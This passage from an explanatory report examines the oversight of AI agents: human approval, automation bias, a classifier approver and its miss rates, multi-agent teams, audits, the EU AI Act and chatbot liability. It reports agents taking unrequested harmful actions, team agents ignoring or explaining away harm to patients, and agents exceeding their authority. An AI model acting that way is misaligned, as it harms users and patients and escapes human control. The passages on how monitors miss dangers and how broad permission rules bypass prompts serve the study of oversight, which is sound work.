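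People seem to take more care over larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They may often reject a plan because they want a different design, so the higher rate doesn't show that they catch more of the dangerous plans. It does suggest that an operator should ask people a few important questions instead of hundreds of small ones.

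### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and to overlook what it misses. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents it as current, the technician follows it, and nobody notices the failure. They also mention a report by the consulting firm Deloitte for the Australian government that contained nonexistent references and an invented quotation from a court. Any checks people made before publication missed these errors.

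In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, though less often than inexperienced ones. They gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested classifications, supposedly from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

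Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did worst on decision-making tasks and better on creative ones. When the people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

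Having a person check a strong model's decisions may not make it reliable. To improve on the model, the person has to know when to overrule it, and someone who is worse at the task will often be worse at judging that too. The model's confidence should help the person decide, but Rabanser's group found little progress on the GAIA benchmark in how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

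The meta-analysis covers studies published from 2020 to mid-2023, before most current assistants existed. In many of these studies, the person gave the final answer, whereas someone who approves an assistant's proposed bookings can only accept or refuse them. They can reject a correct booking but can't replace it with a wrong one.

### A second model as approver

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, makes most of the approval decisions that would otherwise fall to the user. Claude can read files and edit those in the project folder without approval. Most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed commands, but not Claude's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. If the classifier blocks a command, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has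 to decide.

The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study, or 89%. The published totals show how its decisions overlapped with those of the testers:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 |

Using both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, rather than six. The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, much as different models tend to give the same wrong answers.

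The classifier does worse on harder examples. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change to the code hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's history.

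Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result. In 128 deliberately ambiguous cases, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions, many of them file edits that never reach the classifier. None of these miss rates describes ordinary use, because each depends on how the researchers chose their examples.

Across 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. Claude can usually find another way to do the task after a false alarm, so the user loses little time.

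Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the assistant took a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose the mode themselves, and people working on sensitive systems may prefer manual approval, so the difference may partly reflect the work they were doing.

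A classifier makes dangerous actions less frequent, but it will sometimes let one through. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. The tester study leaves some doubt about how much this review adds, unless users review far more carefully than the testers did.

### When no agent feels responsible

Companies increasingly split a job among a team of AI agents, which could in principle catch one another's mistakes. But people often do less about a problem when others could also deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents do the same.

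In the main experiment, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis.

Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose between them. Catching 95% of the cases requires treating at least 27 patients, which raises the average cost to at least $1,445. A program that stays within the budget can treat only 14 patients, so it misses at least half of the cases. The researchers used the share of cases caught as the safety score.

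One study compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, made up of one manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team scored 59 points lower on safety than the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

In a second task, building a news recommender, popularity conflicted with avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A more capable model therefore doesn't reliably make a safer team, and an operator can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent.

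Another Claude model read the transcripts to find out why teams did worse on the sepsis task. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, discovered that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams tested less and found fewer problems. When they found one, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. Each had a narrow assignment, so they were partly just following instructions, and an agent that ignores such limits can also cause harm.

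### What a safety lead and a written specification changed

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways of organising the team. In one, the manager named a programmer safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. In another, the manager wrote safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and every programmer received them.

The table shows how much each arrangement raised the safety score on the sepsis task compared with the ordinary team, averaged over the models. The last column shows the share of that gain that a regression attributes to more testing, discovering and fixing.

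| Arrangement | Gain in safety score | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points (not significant) | 74% |
| Safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. With a lead, the team was more likely to test and repair the complete program. The document hardly changed this, but it probably made the programmers more cautious in their own parts of the program. Together they were the most reliable remedy on both programming tasks, although they only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the recommender.

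Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. An operator who adds a reviewer for each part may therefore gain little unless one agent also has the responsibility and authority to fix the whole system.

In this experiment, catching more sepsis cases meant treating more patients and spending more, so the lead and the document changed which goal the team favoured. A higher safety score therefore doesn't mean the program made fewer mistakes overall. The researchers treat the single agent's choice as the right one. That is reasonable when a missed case is fatal, but another task might call for a different balance.

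Diffusion of responsibility also explained the gap less well on the recommender. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller for most other models. All five were Claude models.

The safety lead is another copy of the model following a prompt, so it can fail in the same ways as the rest of the team. If it overlooks a problem, nothing stops the unsafe program. Longer chains of command can add other problems. Pan and colleagues report that in recent experiments, agents in some hierarchies exceeded their authority more often as delegation grew deeper, even when the team completed more of its work.

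### Auditors whom the companies hire

An auditor can find a check that someone has switched off, or a log that nobody reads. An audit normally comes too late to stop a particular error, such as a wrong booking, so it can improve reliability only if the company corrects what the auditor found.

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord asks for four layers of control:

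1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police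 themselves.

The accord has therefore had no measurable effect on reliability yet. It deals mainly with dangerous capabilities and unauthorised access to computer systems. If the audits work, they may limit how much harm a model can do, but they are unlikely to show whether an airline's assistant applies the fare rules correctly. That depends on the airline's prompts, tools and gates, which the accord does not cover.

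Research on pollution suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

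Auditing an AI company is harder than auditing a factory's emissions, because auditors have no agreed measurement to repeat. But under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, as factories did in Gujarat, where the arrangement worked badly.

### What Article 15 requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act makes reliability a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under Article 15, these systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life. Their developers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The systems must also withstand errors and faults as far as possible, for example by having a backup, and resist attempts to manipulate them.

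Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't define consistency, so it's unclear whether a developer would have to report how often repeated attempts all succeed (pass^k) or only average accuracy. European standards are meant to explain how developers can comply, but the standards committee had not yet published them as of July, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that they were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the Act's demands excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment mainly provided more time and left the Act's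 problems unsolved.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, and it names automation bias as something they should be aware of. It doesn't set how many of the system's errors they must catch. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most developers of stand-alone high-risk systems could assess their own compliance without an outside auditor.

An assistant that changes airline bookings probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one used in a power-grid control room might be if it served as a safety component of the network.

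Article 15 will apply to stand-alone systems eight months before it applies to systems in products. Comparing error rates between the two groups during that period could help researchers measure what the law achieves. However, the groups differ in other ways, and some companies will comply early. Companies would also need to record failures in the same way before and after Article 15 takes effect.

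### Who pays for a wrong answer

Courts can give a company a reason to prevent errors even where no regulation applies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could claim the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Another page on the airline's website gave the correct policy, and Air Canada refused the claim.

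In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also held that the customer had no duty to check one part of the website against another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, or C$812 with interest and fees.

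The decision shows that a company can't count on avoiding liability by treating its assistant as a separate party. But the tribunal handles small claims, and its rulings don't bind other courts. It didn't say how accurate a chatbot has to be, or what tests would amount to reasonable care. The error also dates from November 2022, so the chatbot may well have followed a script instead of using a large language model.

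Liability gives companies more reason to prevent errors when more misled customers bring claims. If one misled customer in 100 brought a claim and won C$812, each wrong answer would cost the airline about C$8 on average, which might not justify much testing. Large claims or bad publicity could strengthen the incentive.

There seems to be no study of whether chatbots became more accurate after the ruling. Such a study would be hard to do because companies rarely publish how many requests their assistants handle. Pan and colleagues point out that without that number, a collection of incidents can show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. They call for public registers that record how much each system is used.

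### Whether oversight will last

More capable models may also be harder for people and monitoring software to oversee. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute report that many of the properties that make effective oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One reply is that permissions enforced in code don't depend on reading a model's reasoning. The airline's check on basic economy tickets would work just as well if nobody understood why the model had requested a change, as long as the model couldn't bypass the check.

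Permissions cover only the actions that somebody foresaw, and only if that person configured them correctly. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run. Such a program can delete files or send data elsewhere, so users who meant to skip a few prompts had in practice approved almost any action.

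Software enforces such a rule exactly as the user wrote it. Auto mode ignores rules on a list of overly broad ones, but Anthropic concedes that the list will always be incomplete.
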